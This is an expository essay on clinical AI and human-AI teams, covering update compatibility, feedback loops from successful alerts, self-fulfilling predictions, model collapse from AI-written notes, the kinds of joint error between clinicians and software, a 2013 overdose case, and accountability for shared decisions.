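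Clinicians learn from experience which outputs to trust, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to the hospital after discharge. The program is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps following its advice for them.

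Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

A score of 1 means the new version makes no new errors. Suppose that, of 1,000 scans, the old version is right on 900, the new one on 930, and both on 850.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 850 | 50 |
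| Old version wrong | 80 | 20 |

The score is 850/900, or 0.94. Accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%, a net gain of 30 scans, because the program corrected 80 errors but made 50 new ones. All 50 new errors are on scans where a radiologist could have learned to trust the program.

Suppose a radiologist had learned exactly which 900 scans the old version got right. She followed it on those and read the other 100 herself, getting 80 of them right, for a total of 980. If she keeps the same habits after the update, she will get 850 + 80 = 930 right, which is 50 fewer than before, even though the program alone gets 30 more right. The program's 80 corrections don't help her because they are on scans where she ignores it. Once she has learned the new version's weaknesses equally well, she could reach 986 if she still gets 80% right on the scans she reads herself.

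No radiologist knows a program that well. A radiologist who could not tell the program's good answers from its bad ones, and followed it equally often on every kind of scan, would do better with the new version. An incompatible update therefore most harms clinicians who have learned the most about the old version. The UK radiologists who built up a "biography" of their mammogram software would have been at greater risk from such an update than a newcomer.

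To test the effect, Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game in which they decided whether objects were defective. They could accept a program's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the correct answer worked out for no reward. The program was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its answers would break even on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Players did worse than they would have with no update if the new version made errors on different objects, and better if it made no new errors.

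The players' performance stabilized again within the remaining 75 rounds, but they had no expertise in the task and received immediate feedback, which clinicians rarely get. A radiologist who learns the true diagnosis weeks later, if at all, could take much longer to notice that the software's errors had changed.

Bansal and colleagues also tested how compatible updates are under ordinary retraining, by training models on 200 records and then on 5,000. For one type of model that predicted death in the hospital, the compatibility score was only 0.40, even though the second version was better at ranking patients by risk. Another type scored 0.76. A commercial product's first version would normally be trained on far more than 200 patients, so its updates are probably more compatible than these. Developers can penalize new errors during training. Bansal and colleagues found that a moderate penalty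 made updates more compatible with little loss of performance, but a stronger one could make the new version noticeably less accurate.

The score requires an answer that is either right or wrong, so it doesn't suit a program that gives a probability. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) proposes a version of the score for risk models, based on how they rank patients. Manufacturers could include either measure in a change control plan. The FDA recommends testing a modified device against both the original and the most recent version, but the manufacturer proposes the measures. A comparison of overall accuracy alone would not reveal the 50 new errors.

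### How successful alerts corrupt later data

Retraining can also do harm for a less obvious reason. Consider a program that estimates the chance that a patient on a ward will deteriorate, and alerts staff if the chance is 30% or more. Among patients with a certain combination of test results, 40% deteriorate if nobody intervenes. Treatment halves the risk to 20%, and staff give it to 80% of the patients the program flags. The hospital's records will then show this rate of deterioration:

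0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%

If a developer retrains the model on these records without accounting for treatment, the model will estimate the risk for such patients at 24%. That is below the threshold, so the alerts will stop. If treatment depended on the alerts, the risk will return to 40%, and 400 of every 1,000 such patients will deteriorate instead of 240.

If the developer retrains the model again using only these untreated patients, the estimate returns to 40% and the alerts resume. Pooling old and new records only delays the problem. With equal numbers of patients from before and after the launch, the estimate is 32%, which keeps the alerts on. Adding another equal batch of treated patients lowers it to about 29%, and the alerts stop.

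The general formula is:

recorded risk = untreated risk × (1 − share treated × reduction in risk)

With the numbers above, the alerts disappear if staff treat more than half of the flagged patients. A hospital that acts on 40% of alerts will record a risk of 32% and keep the alerts, while a more diligent hospital that acts on 80% will lose them. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued more generally in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in 2019 that the more effective a model and the treatments it prompts are, the faster the model will appear to degrade.

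The example assumes that clinicians stop treating these patients when the alerts stop. After a year of alerts, clinicians might recognize the pattern themselves and keep treating them, or they might have come to rely on the alerts and stopped looking for the pattern.

This is co-adaptation, because staff respond to the alerts and their actions then change the data. Both adjustments make sense given the information available, yet patients end up unprotected.

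Even if nobody retrains the model, successful treatment can make its predictions look too high. The program predicts that 40% of these patients will deteriorate, but with treatment only 24% do. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn that this can undermine clinicians' trust and discourage them from using a program that is helping. A ward nurse who sees flagged patients stay well may reasonably conclude that the alerts are false, especially if she doesn't know which patients would have deteriorated without treatment.

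### Predictions that make themselves true

The alerts in this example are self-defeating predictions, because people act on them and prevent the predicted outcome. A prediction can also be self-fulfilling. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a patient's predicted chance of death is high, and the patient then dies.

Balcarcel and colleagues describe how retraining could entrench such a prediction. In their invented example, a hospital has a few machines that add oxygen to the blood outside the body. Because the treatment is scarce and risky, the hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital therefore stops offering them the treatment, more of them die, and the retrained model predicts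 0%. If the machines improve, nobody will find out whether these patients could now benefit, because none of them receives the treatment.

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this kind of loop with the records of 31,269 intensive care patients, about 10% of whom had died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated clinician trusted it, the researchers changed the patient's record from survival to death. They then updated the model on the altered records and repeated the process. When clinicians trusted every prediction, the share of survivors for whom the model wrongly predicted death grew with each update. This share grew much more slowly when clinicians were more skeptical. With the loop present, a model that nobody had updated since 1997 outperformed one updated every year.

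The simulation shows that the loop can damage a model, but it probably overstates how fast this happens. It assumes that a patient dies whenever a clinician trusts a false prediction. In practice, many patients would survive the resulting change in care, and other doctors or the family might object to the change.

A self-fulfilling prediction is also hard to detect by checking accuracy. A common measure of accuracy is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. The AUC of Adam and colleagues' model stayed about the same while its false predictions of death multiplied.

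*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that a model's AUC can even improve as patients do worse. In its hypothetical example, a center that gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It uses a model to reserve treatment for those likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose treatment are those it would have helped more.

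Suppose the center has 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing tumors. Of those with slow-growing tumors, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without. When the center treated everyone, 100 of the 200 patients survived and the model's AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy only 80 survive, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. Someone monitoring only the AUC would think the model had improved.

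Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a lower AUC can be a sign of success, for example when a hospital that previously treated nobody starts treating high-risk patients and the treatment works. Interpreting a change in AUC therefore requires knowing who received treatment before and after the model was introduced. Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a previous policy of treating everyone or nobody, but their numerical experiments produced harmful self-fulfilling predictions without extreme assumptions about how well treatment works.

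They also prove a result about calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates. They conclude that a model is useless for treatment decisions if it is well calibrated both before and after clinicians start using it, because it has not changed the outcome. This seems too strong, since a model could help doctors stop giving a treatment that never worked, which would spare patients the side effects without changing how many survive. But the result gives hospitals good reason to be suspicious of a vendor who presents unchanged calibration as proof that an alert is saving lives.

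### From simulations to working hospitals

The most detailed estimates of retraining's effects also come from simulation. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions from two US health systems. They trained models to predict death or kidney injury, then changed some records as if a correct warning had prevented the outcome. In one simulation, only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death. After a single retraining, with sensitivity set at 90%, the model's specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so the share of survivors with a false alarm rose from 56% to 73%.

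Successful treatment may not account for the whole loss. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1% of patients whom the model correctly expected to survive would die because its reassurance led to neglect. These deaths look unpredictable in the data, so a model that must still catch 90% of deaths has to flag many more patients. The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining, depending on the simulated conditions.

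One program can also corrupt the data used to train another. Kidney injury often precedes death, so preventing it prevents some deaths. When Vaid and colleagues simulated a kidney program whose correct warnings prevented the injury half the time, 185 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data for a separate mortality model became survivals. The mortality model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. Its developers could have made no mistakes and still not known why it got worse, particularly if another department had bought the kidney program.

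Evidence from working hospitals supports parts of this account. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) noted that researchers had observed feedback loops, in which a model's biases enter its future training data, in predictive policing but not yet in healthcare. Since then, trials have shown that software can change both outcomes and records. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes preliminary results from a randomized trial in which an early warning system based on nurses' records reduced deaths by 35.6%. If the effect is that large, a model trained only on patients treated with the system would underestimate the risk of death without it by about a third. In Nairobi, clinicians with the program wrote notes that triggered fewer red alerts, so a model trained on those notes would learn from text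 that an earlier program had helped shape.

Neither trial followed a model through retraining, so they don't show how large the damage would be in practice. Vaid and colleagues cite a hospital that withdrew a sepsis model because of the COVID-19 pandemic, but the cause there was a sudden change in patients, not the model's own influence. A hospital that finds its program performing worse has to work out which of these is the cause. Retraining on recent records is a sensible response to a change in patients, but it can make matters worse if the program appears inaccurate because its alerts are working.

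### Learning what would have happened without the program

Recording who received treatment could let a model estimate two risks for the patients in the ward example, 40% without treatment and 20% with it, and base its alerts on the risk without treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend this approach, which they call prediction under intervention. But the 20% of flagged patients who went untreated may differ from the rest. If staff skipped treatment for those who looked well, fewer than 40% of them would deteriorate, and the model would still underestimate the risk. Vaid and colleagues tried two simpler fixes, marking the patients whose predictions staff had acted on and removing those patients from the data, but neither fully restored performance.

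Recording treatments is also often impractical, according to *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024), particularly in the UK, where most healthcare settings lack the necessary digital systems. The paper considers using a hold-out set instead, a group of patients whose doctors do not see the score. These patients' records show what happens under ordinary care, so developers can safely use them to update the model.

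This protects later patients but puts those in the hold-out set at risk. In the ward example, withholding alerts from 100 high-risk patients would mean that 40 deteriorate instead of 24. A hospital might accept this for a new program whose benefit is unproven, since those patients may lose nothing and the comparison could show that the program doesn't work. Withholding alerts is much harder to justify once a trial has shown that they save lives, which is also when ordinary records become least reliable for retraining.

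### When language models learn from AI-written notes

Language models create another feedback loop because they write part of the medical record. A doctor may use a language model to draft a note, and a month later a second doctor may use one to summarize the chart that contains it. If the note left out a symptom, the summary will probably leave it out too. This can happen without any retraining, and the second doctor may have no way to tell which sentences a colleague wrote from observation.

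Retraining on such notes could spread the problem well beyond one patient. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), researchers at the National University of Singapore analyzed more than 800,000 synthetic data points to study what happens when models train on text and images that earlier models generated. The output became more generic with each generation. Rare but dangerous findings disappeared, including pneumothorax (air leaking into the space around a lung), and the patients described were increasingly middle-aged men. The rate of false reassurance tripled to 40%. Physicians who did not know where the documents came from judged them clinically useless after two generations.

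Hospital records still contain much that people wrote or instruments measured, so any decline there should be slower than in an experiment where nobody checked the output. The researchers attribute the decline in the experiment to the lack of mandatory human verification. But a clinician checking a fluent draft is more likely to notice a false statement than an omission, and rare findings are lost when drafts leave them out. A doctor who wasn't in the room when the patient described the symptom has nothing to compare the draft with.

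## What counts as an error of the pair

When a doctor signs an AI-drafted note that leaves out a symptom, the record is wrong, and both the doctor and the program had a part in that. Calling this a joint error is easier than saying what makes it an error and how much each contributed.

### Error and harm

An error is a failure to meet a standard, and people judge clinical decisions by two standards. The first is the truth about the patient, by which a radiologist who reports a clean scan has erred if there was a bleed. The second is whether the decision was reasonable given what the clinician could have known at the time.

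A decision can be an error by one standard and not by the other. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a "deferential radiologist" who suspects that a tumor is malignant. A program with a better record than his rates it as very likely benign. He has disagreed with the program before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumor is malignant and the patient dies. The radiologist made an error if he is judged by the truth, but he may not have if he is judged by what was reasonable, especially if his profession already accepts deferring to a well-tested program as good practice.

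*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes a similar distinction in research on AI advice. Accepting advice is appropriate under outcome-graded reliance if the advice turns out to be correct, and under strategy-graded reliance if the program could be expected to do better than the person. The paper criticizes the first definition because it depends on facts that nobody has when deciding. That is a good reason not to use it to assign blame, but it is still the better standard for counting errors, because a missed bleed is an error even if the decision was sensible.

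The correct answers used to identify errors often come from other clinicians. The maker of the head-scan program Scaida used three neuroradiologists' readings as the correct answers. Treatment decisions may have no single correct answer. For *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a panel of 29 physicians judged 4,249 possible actions across 100 real requests for specialist advice, rating how far the benefit of each outweighed the harm. An error could then be recommending something inappropriate (commission) or leaving out something the patient needed (omission).

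Error is separate from harm, since a missed bleed may stop by itself and a patient may die even when the radiologist finds the bleed. Wu and colleagues measured the potential for harm, because no patient received the advice they tested. Individual language models gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory grades actual harm. Of 811 serious events that hospitals and other facilities linked to prescribing errors between 2004 and 2016, about two-thirds involved temporary harm that needed treatment, and nearly 5% involved a life-saving intervention or a death. The same error could fall into either group, depending on the drug and the patient.

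### Four ways to miss a bleed

Suppose 100 patients have a bleed. A radiologist reading alone would miss 10 of them, and a program that flags scans would miss 12 if a hospital simply acted on its output. Working together, they miss seven. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out false alarms, which are errors too.)

| Who would miss the bleed alone | Patients | Missed together | Kind of joint error |
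| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 3 | 3 | Both would have erred alone |
| Only the program | 9 | 2 | She followed a wrong output |
| Only the radiologist | 7 | 1 | She overrode a right output |
| Neither | 81 | 1 | Neither would have erred alone |

The fourth kind can happen when a radiologist has seen many false flags. The program correctly flags a scan and moves it to the top of the queue. The radiologist would have found the bleed in an ordinary reading, but the night's first nine flags were false, so she looks quickly at the tenth and dismisses it. Of the seven misses, only this one passes the strict test for a joint decision, because the result differs from what either the radiologist or the program would have produced alone.

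A hospital that kept only the program's output and the final report could not sort the misses this way. Its files would show no flag and a clean report for both of the first two kinds, and a flag and a clean report for both of the last two. The near miss at the Danish breast clinic, where two radiologists overlooked tissue that the program had flagged, could have been either of the last two kinds, since nobody knows what the radiologists would have seen without the program.

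Researchers can separate the kinds of error only with a human-first protocol, in which the clinician answers before seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 used a sequential design, typically a human-first one. But 20 of the 22 also used novices, so the kinds of error have mostly been separated in people who aren't experts in the task.

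*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance on the advice when it agrees with the person's first answer, even if that answer was recorded. In the three cases that both would miss, the absence of a flag may have had no effect on the radiologist, or it may have reassured her just as she was about to take a second look.

### Taking the software away

After a miss, people naturally ask what would have happened if the radiologist had not used the software. In the example, she would have found three of the seven missed bleeds. She missed two of those because she followed a wrong output, and neither she nor the software would have missed the third alone. She would have missed the other four anyway.

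If the hospital had instead acted on the program's output alone, it would have caught two of the seven bleeds, the one where the radiologist overrode the program and, again, the one that neither would have missed alone. So an investigator who asks only what would have happened without the software, or only what would have happened without the radiologist, will tend to find fault with whichever one they imagine removing. Removing either one would not have changed the outcome for the three bleeds that both would have missed, so under this test neither made a difference, although both were wrong.

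The test is also little help in deciding whether the hospital should keep the program. The radiologist would miss 10 bleeds without the program. With it, she finds six of those 10 but misses three others, so she misses seven in total. The hospital can, at least in principle, identify the three patients the program made worse off by reviewing the missed bleeds. The six it helped are harder to notice, because their reports were correct and nobody has a reason to investigate them.

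### When the baseline moves

Suppose the radiologist uses the program for several years and loses some of her unaided skill. Reading alone, she would now also miss the two bleeds she earlier missed because she followed the program. The program hasn't changed, and the same seven patients go undiagnosed.

| | At launch | Years later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both would have erred alone | 3 | 5 |
| She followed a wrong output | 2 | 0 |
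| She overrode a right output | 1 | 1 |
| Neither would have erred alone | 1 | 1 |
| Total missed together | 7 | 7 |
| She would miss alone | 10 | 12 |

An investigator who asks what would have happened without the software will now attribute one miss to it instead of three, because the other two count as errors the clinician would have made anyway. The software's apparent benefit has also grown from three bleeds to five, although no patient is better off. Deskilling therefore hides the software's part in the errors and makes the hospital's case for keeping it look stronger.

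The colonoscopy studies gave mixed evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way, but the problem arises whenever the baseline changes, including when it rises. If the radiologist had learned from the program to find one of the three bleeds that both used to miss, but still deferred to the program on that scan, the miss would now count as one where she followed a wrong output, and the program would look worse because it had taught her something.

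The trouble comes from confusing what would have happened if the program had been down that morning with what would have happened if the hospital had never bought it. The first question depends on the radiologist's present skill and is the right one for planning for an outage. The second depends on the skill she would have kept without the program, and is the right one for judging how the software has affected patients over the years. It is also much harder to answer, because a hospital without the program might have hired another radiologist or sent its night scans elsewhere.

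A hospital could record how well its radiologists read scans before the launch and compare later misses with that. But it would need nearly 4,000 bleeds before the launch, and as many after, to reliably distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 12% using different scans in each period. It could instead ask what a competent radiologist would have found. That baseline doesn't fall when one person's skill does, but it will fall if the whole profession relies on the same kind of program.

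### Do pairs beat their better member?

The invented pair misses seven bleeds, while its better member, the radiologist, would miss 10 alone. Real pairs often do worse than this.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary.

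The average concealed a large difference. The pair outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments cited by Vaccaro and colleagues, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI again 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The invented radiologist is slightly better than her program, so she belongs to the group in which pairing helped.

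Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same team's update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI and draws on 420 papers, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but dividing the work may not have been the cause.

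When answers are yes or no, the four kinds of error help explain the shortfall. A pair does worse than its software only if the clinician overrules more right outputs than wrong ones. The hypothetical radiologist overrules seven wrong outputs and two right ones, so the pair makes five fewer errors than the program alone. As the earlier count of over- and under-reliance showed, improving on a program becomes harder as it gets more accurate, because more of the outputs she could overrule are right.

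Trials with physicians mostly fit this pattern. In the GPT-4 trial described earlier, the model alone scored far higher than the physicians who had access to it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes two later randomized trials. In a 2025 trial of treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly beat the model alone. In a 2026 trial, physicians improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

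Wu and colleagues come closest to showing where the losses occur. They randomized the order in which 101 US physicians worked with conventional resources, with the language model GPT-5.4 or with any tool they liked. The AI improved the physicians' plans, but the assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out the model's useful recommendations. If they had included these, their plans would have been better than both their actual plans and the model's, so the physicians evidently had something to add. When they used the AI, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it.

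These are written cases, and a physician at the bedside may know things that the record leaves out. But physicians who ignore good advice in an experiment, when they have nothing else to do, seem unlikely to follow more of it on a busy ward.

Physicians also use AI advice to correct many of their own mistakes. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), after seeing the AI's advice, physicians corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong first diagnoses, depending on the physician. For every senior physician, these corrections outnumbered the changes from right to wrong. However, more than half of the wrong first diagnoses were not corrected, and these would include cases where the AI was also wrong and cases where the physician overrode it.

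The errors that remain when doctors use AI may be harder to catch. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports a randomized trial that 76 physicians completed. Those with the AI diagnosed rare diseases more accurately than those with only an internet search, but they were more often highly confident when wrong. A doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

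### Thirty-eight and a half pills

In 2013, a children's hospital run by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) admitted a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease for a routine colonoscopy. That evening he took 38½ pills of the antibiotic Septra instead of the one he was due. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, reconstructed what happened in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015) from interviews with the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse. The hospital's programs and machines were ordinary and used no AI, which makes it easier to follow what each part did.

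The error began when a pharmacist asked the resident physician to change her original order so that the dose would be 160 milligrams (Salber, 2015, *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*). The resident typed 160, meaning the total, but the order screen recorded it as 160 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Salber attributes this to a setting that kept the last unit used, while EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, describes a default for children under 40 kilograms. Either way, the program multiplied correctly. For a boy of 38.5 kilograms, 160 milligrams per kilogram comes to 6,160 milligrams, or 38½ pills of 160 milligrams each, though no one had wanted that dose.

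An alert then warned the resident that the dose was too high. With a long list of tasks and other sick children to see, she assumed it was another pointless warning and clicked out of it. According to *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide from the US government's patient-safety website, PSNet, colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", and on most days that was fairly good advice.

The order went back to the pharmacy with a physician's signature, and a robot packed the pills. According to EyeWorld, Wachter thinks a person counting them out might have noticed something wrong.

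The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) reports that the nurse thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She had previously given this antibiotic only as a liquid or through a vein. Zablocki's *Understand How Digital Medicine Is Changing Health Care* (2016) adds that she was covering an unfamiliar unit that night, in a hospital that often gives unusual treatments. She scanned the barcode, and the screen confirmed the number of pills. She wondered whether the boy was in a research program, and gave him the pills. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so he did not object.

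Later he became anxious and mildly confused, with tingling so strong that he felt "numb all over" (The Hospitalist, *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare*, 2016). About six hours after taking the pills, he had a seizure and stopped breathing. An emergency team revived him, and he spent several days in intensive care but had no lasting effects.

This chain seems to have had many checks, but few could have caught the error, because the mistake was in the order. The robot packed what the order specified, and the barcode scan confirmed that the pills matched it. Only the alert and the nurse, who had doubts, compared the dose with anything else, such as a normal dose or what a patient usually swallows. The scan made things worse by giving the nurse a reason to dismiss a correct doubt. Wachter told The World that people defer to technology because they are "so used to it being righter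 than we are".

Which of the four kinds this error belongs to depends on which program counts as "the software." The resident intended the right dose, and the alert correctly flagged the order as wrong, so in a sense neither would have erred alone. But the order screen was also software, and it turned her correct intention into a wrong order, which she signed. She followed a wrong output from the screen and dismissed a correct one from the alert. The four kinds work well when one clinician reads one program's answer, but an investigator of a case like this has to apply them to each step.

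Asking what would have happened without the software doesn't settle it either. If the resident had prescribed on paper, she would probably have written "160 mg" and the boy would have received one pill. He would probably also have been safe if she had read the alert, if a person had counted the pills, or if the head nurse had been free. All of these made a difference, and the question gives no way of ranking them. Wachter said in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) that the computer system had acted "partly as the perpetrator", yet he also thinks patients are "far safer with computers than without them". These views are compatible because, as in the invented example, software can prevent more errors than it causes and still have caused this one.

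### What an investigator would need

Wachter could reconstruct the overdose because the people involved talked to him. Computer records could show the order, the alert and the click that dismissed it, but not the nurse's hesitation. For a program that gives advice, an investigator would want at least the following.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- |
| Program version, threshold and default settings at that moment | Whether the same output would appear again |
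| The patient data the program had | Whether the program was wrong or lacked something |
| What the screen displayed, when, and to whom | Whether the clinician could have seen the advice |
| The clinician's judgment before seeing it | Which of the four kinds of error occurred |
| What she did next, and her reason for any override | Whether she followed the advice, and why |
| How many alerts she had received, and how many were right | Whether ignoring this one was reasonable |
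| What the patient received and what turned out to be true | Whether there was an error, and whether it did harm |

The software's part in a shared decision is becoming easier to record. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an emergency-care program that logs every question it answers, the patient data it used, the probability it gave to each option and the rule that turned the probabilities into an action. A reviewer can remove one test result and run the case again. When the researchers removed two blood tests for pancreatic enzymes, the program's accuracy on patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points, while removing the imaging reports made no difference. In four cases the program gave a wrong answer with high confidence, and they traced each error to a single imaging report. An ordinary language model's written explanation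 is less useful for tracing errors because it may leave out the findings that led to the decision.

Rerunning the program shows only what the software would have done. The clinician's unaided decision can't be recovered the same way, because she now knows how the case ended and her skill may have changed. A hospital could choose a random sample of scans, perhaps one in 20, and ask radiologists to commit to an answer on each before seeing the software's output. That would show how often each kind of error occurs and whether unaided skill is falling. It usually wouldn't help with the patient who was harmed, because that patient's scan would have only a one in 20 chance of being in the sample.

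Alert logs also have to be linked to records of what happened to the patient. PSNet describes a study in which investigators reviewed every antibiotic prescription where a prescriber had overridden an alert. In many cases an overdose had reached the patient and caused symptoms. The alert log alone would have shown only that doctors were overriding warnings, which they do routinely.

Hospitals must also decide which cases to examine. To find errors that the clinician and the program both made, they have to check some of the cases in which the two agreed. Disagreements are easier to find, and in each one either the clinician or the program must be wrong, but reviewing only those would catch just two of the seven misses in the invented example. In the other five, the program raised no flag and the radiologist reported a clean scan, so nothing would prompt anyone to look again until the patient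 got worse.

Some log entries will be of little value. Many systems make doctors give a reason before they can dismiss an alert. One doctor told EyeWorld that they always entered "Benefit outweighs risk" because that made the message go away.

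## Whether the pair itself can be held accountable

A doctor who dismisses an alert by entering "Benefit outweighs risk" has given a reason but has not been held accountable, because nobody questions the reason and the doctor faces no consequences if it is a bad one. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's study of public institutions, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment. The actor may then face consequences. If clinicians and software really decide as pairs, perhaps the pair could be the actor.

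### Accountability, blame and liability

A radiologist who reported a clean scan for a patient with a bleed may face a disciplinary tribunal of other doctors. She tells the tribunal what she did, its members question her, and they reach a judgment. She may keep practicing, have to retrain or lose her license. For Bovens, the possibility of such consequences separates accountability from merely supplying information, even if the tribunal imposes none. A hospital that publishes its error rates is transparent, but it is accountable for them only if somebody in particular can demand an explanation. The radiologist may also have to answer to her employer, a court and the patient's family, who will all want to know different things.

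This sense of accountability is narrower than the everyday accountability that Procter and colleagues observed among people planning treatment together. It also differs from accountability as a term of praise. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an official or an organization. People can praise a hospital for its accountable use of software without knowing who would have to answer if the software failed.

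Responsibility can be forward-looking or backward-looking. A radiologist on duty is responsible for reading the emergency scans, and she may later be responsible for having missed something on one. Kropp and Renner reserve "responsibility" for the forward-looking duty and use "accountability" for the backward-looking one. Many other writers use "responsibility" for both, so when they write that a doctor and a program share responsibility, they may mean that the two share a task or share the blame.

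Blame is a judgment that someone did wrong, and it doesn't require that person to answer to anyone. A family can blame a doctor who has since died, for example. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can fall on someone whom nobody blames, such as a hospital that must pay for an employee's mistake. A patient might receive either compensation or a full explanation without the other.

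### What it takes to answer for a decision

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) point out in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that philosophers since Aristotle have tied responsibility to knowledge and control. Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues apply both conditions to clinical software in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*. To be held responsible, a radiologist should have been able to know what she was doing, which is harder if she can't interpret the program's output. She should also have been able to act differently, but she has no control over the data that went into the program.

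Bovens's definition implies further conditions that he does not list. Since the forum meets after the event, whoever made the decision must still exist and be recognizable as the same actor. The actor must be able to give reasons and respond to challenges. It must also be able to bear consequences, which means having something to lose and being able to act differently afterward.

An accountable party needs a lasting identity, knowledge, control, and the ability to give reasons, bear consequences and change. A tired radiologist on a busy night may have had little knowledge or control, and a fair tribunal would take that into account. But she can appear before the tribunal, and it is not obvious that she and her software could do so as a pair.

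### The case for the pair

The argument for holding the pair accountable can take this form:

1. The clinician and the software together made the decision.
2. Whoever made a decision should answer for it.
3. The pair is able to answer.
4. So the pair should answer for the decision.

Holding the pair accountable is most appealing when neither party would have erred alone. If a radiologist misses a bleed by dismissing a correct flag after nine false ones, it seems harsh to blame the radiologist entirely, but the program was right about that patient. This may look like a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone should answer even though nobody meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. There would be no gap if the pair could answer for the harm.

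Van Voorst's hybrid decision-making unit fits the first premise, but she does not make the whole argument. She repeats N. Katherine Hayles's warning that no suitable ethical framework exists for such units, and leaves others to develop one.

The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, goes much further. The "skin bag" is the body of the individual human, whom people usually regard as the one who acts. Hanson instead attributes an action to an "extended agency" made up of all the people and things it required. One of his examples is Eurotransplant, a computerized system that ranks patients waiting for organs by compatibility, age, waiting time, distance from the donor and the balance between countries. He argues that if people, databases and computers all contribute to the ranking, moral responsibility for it belongs to them as a whole.

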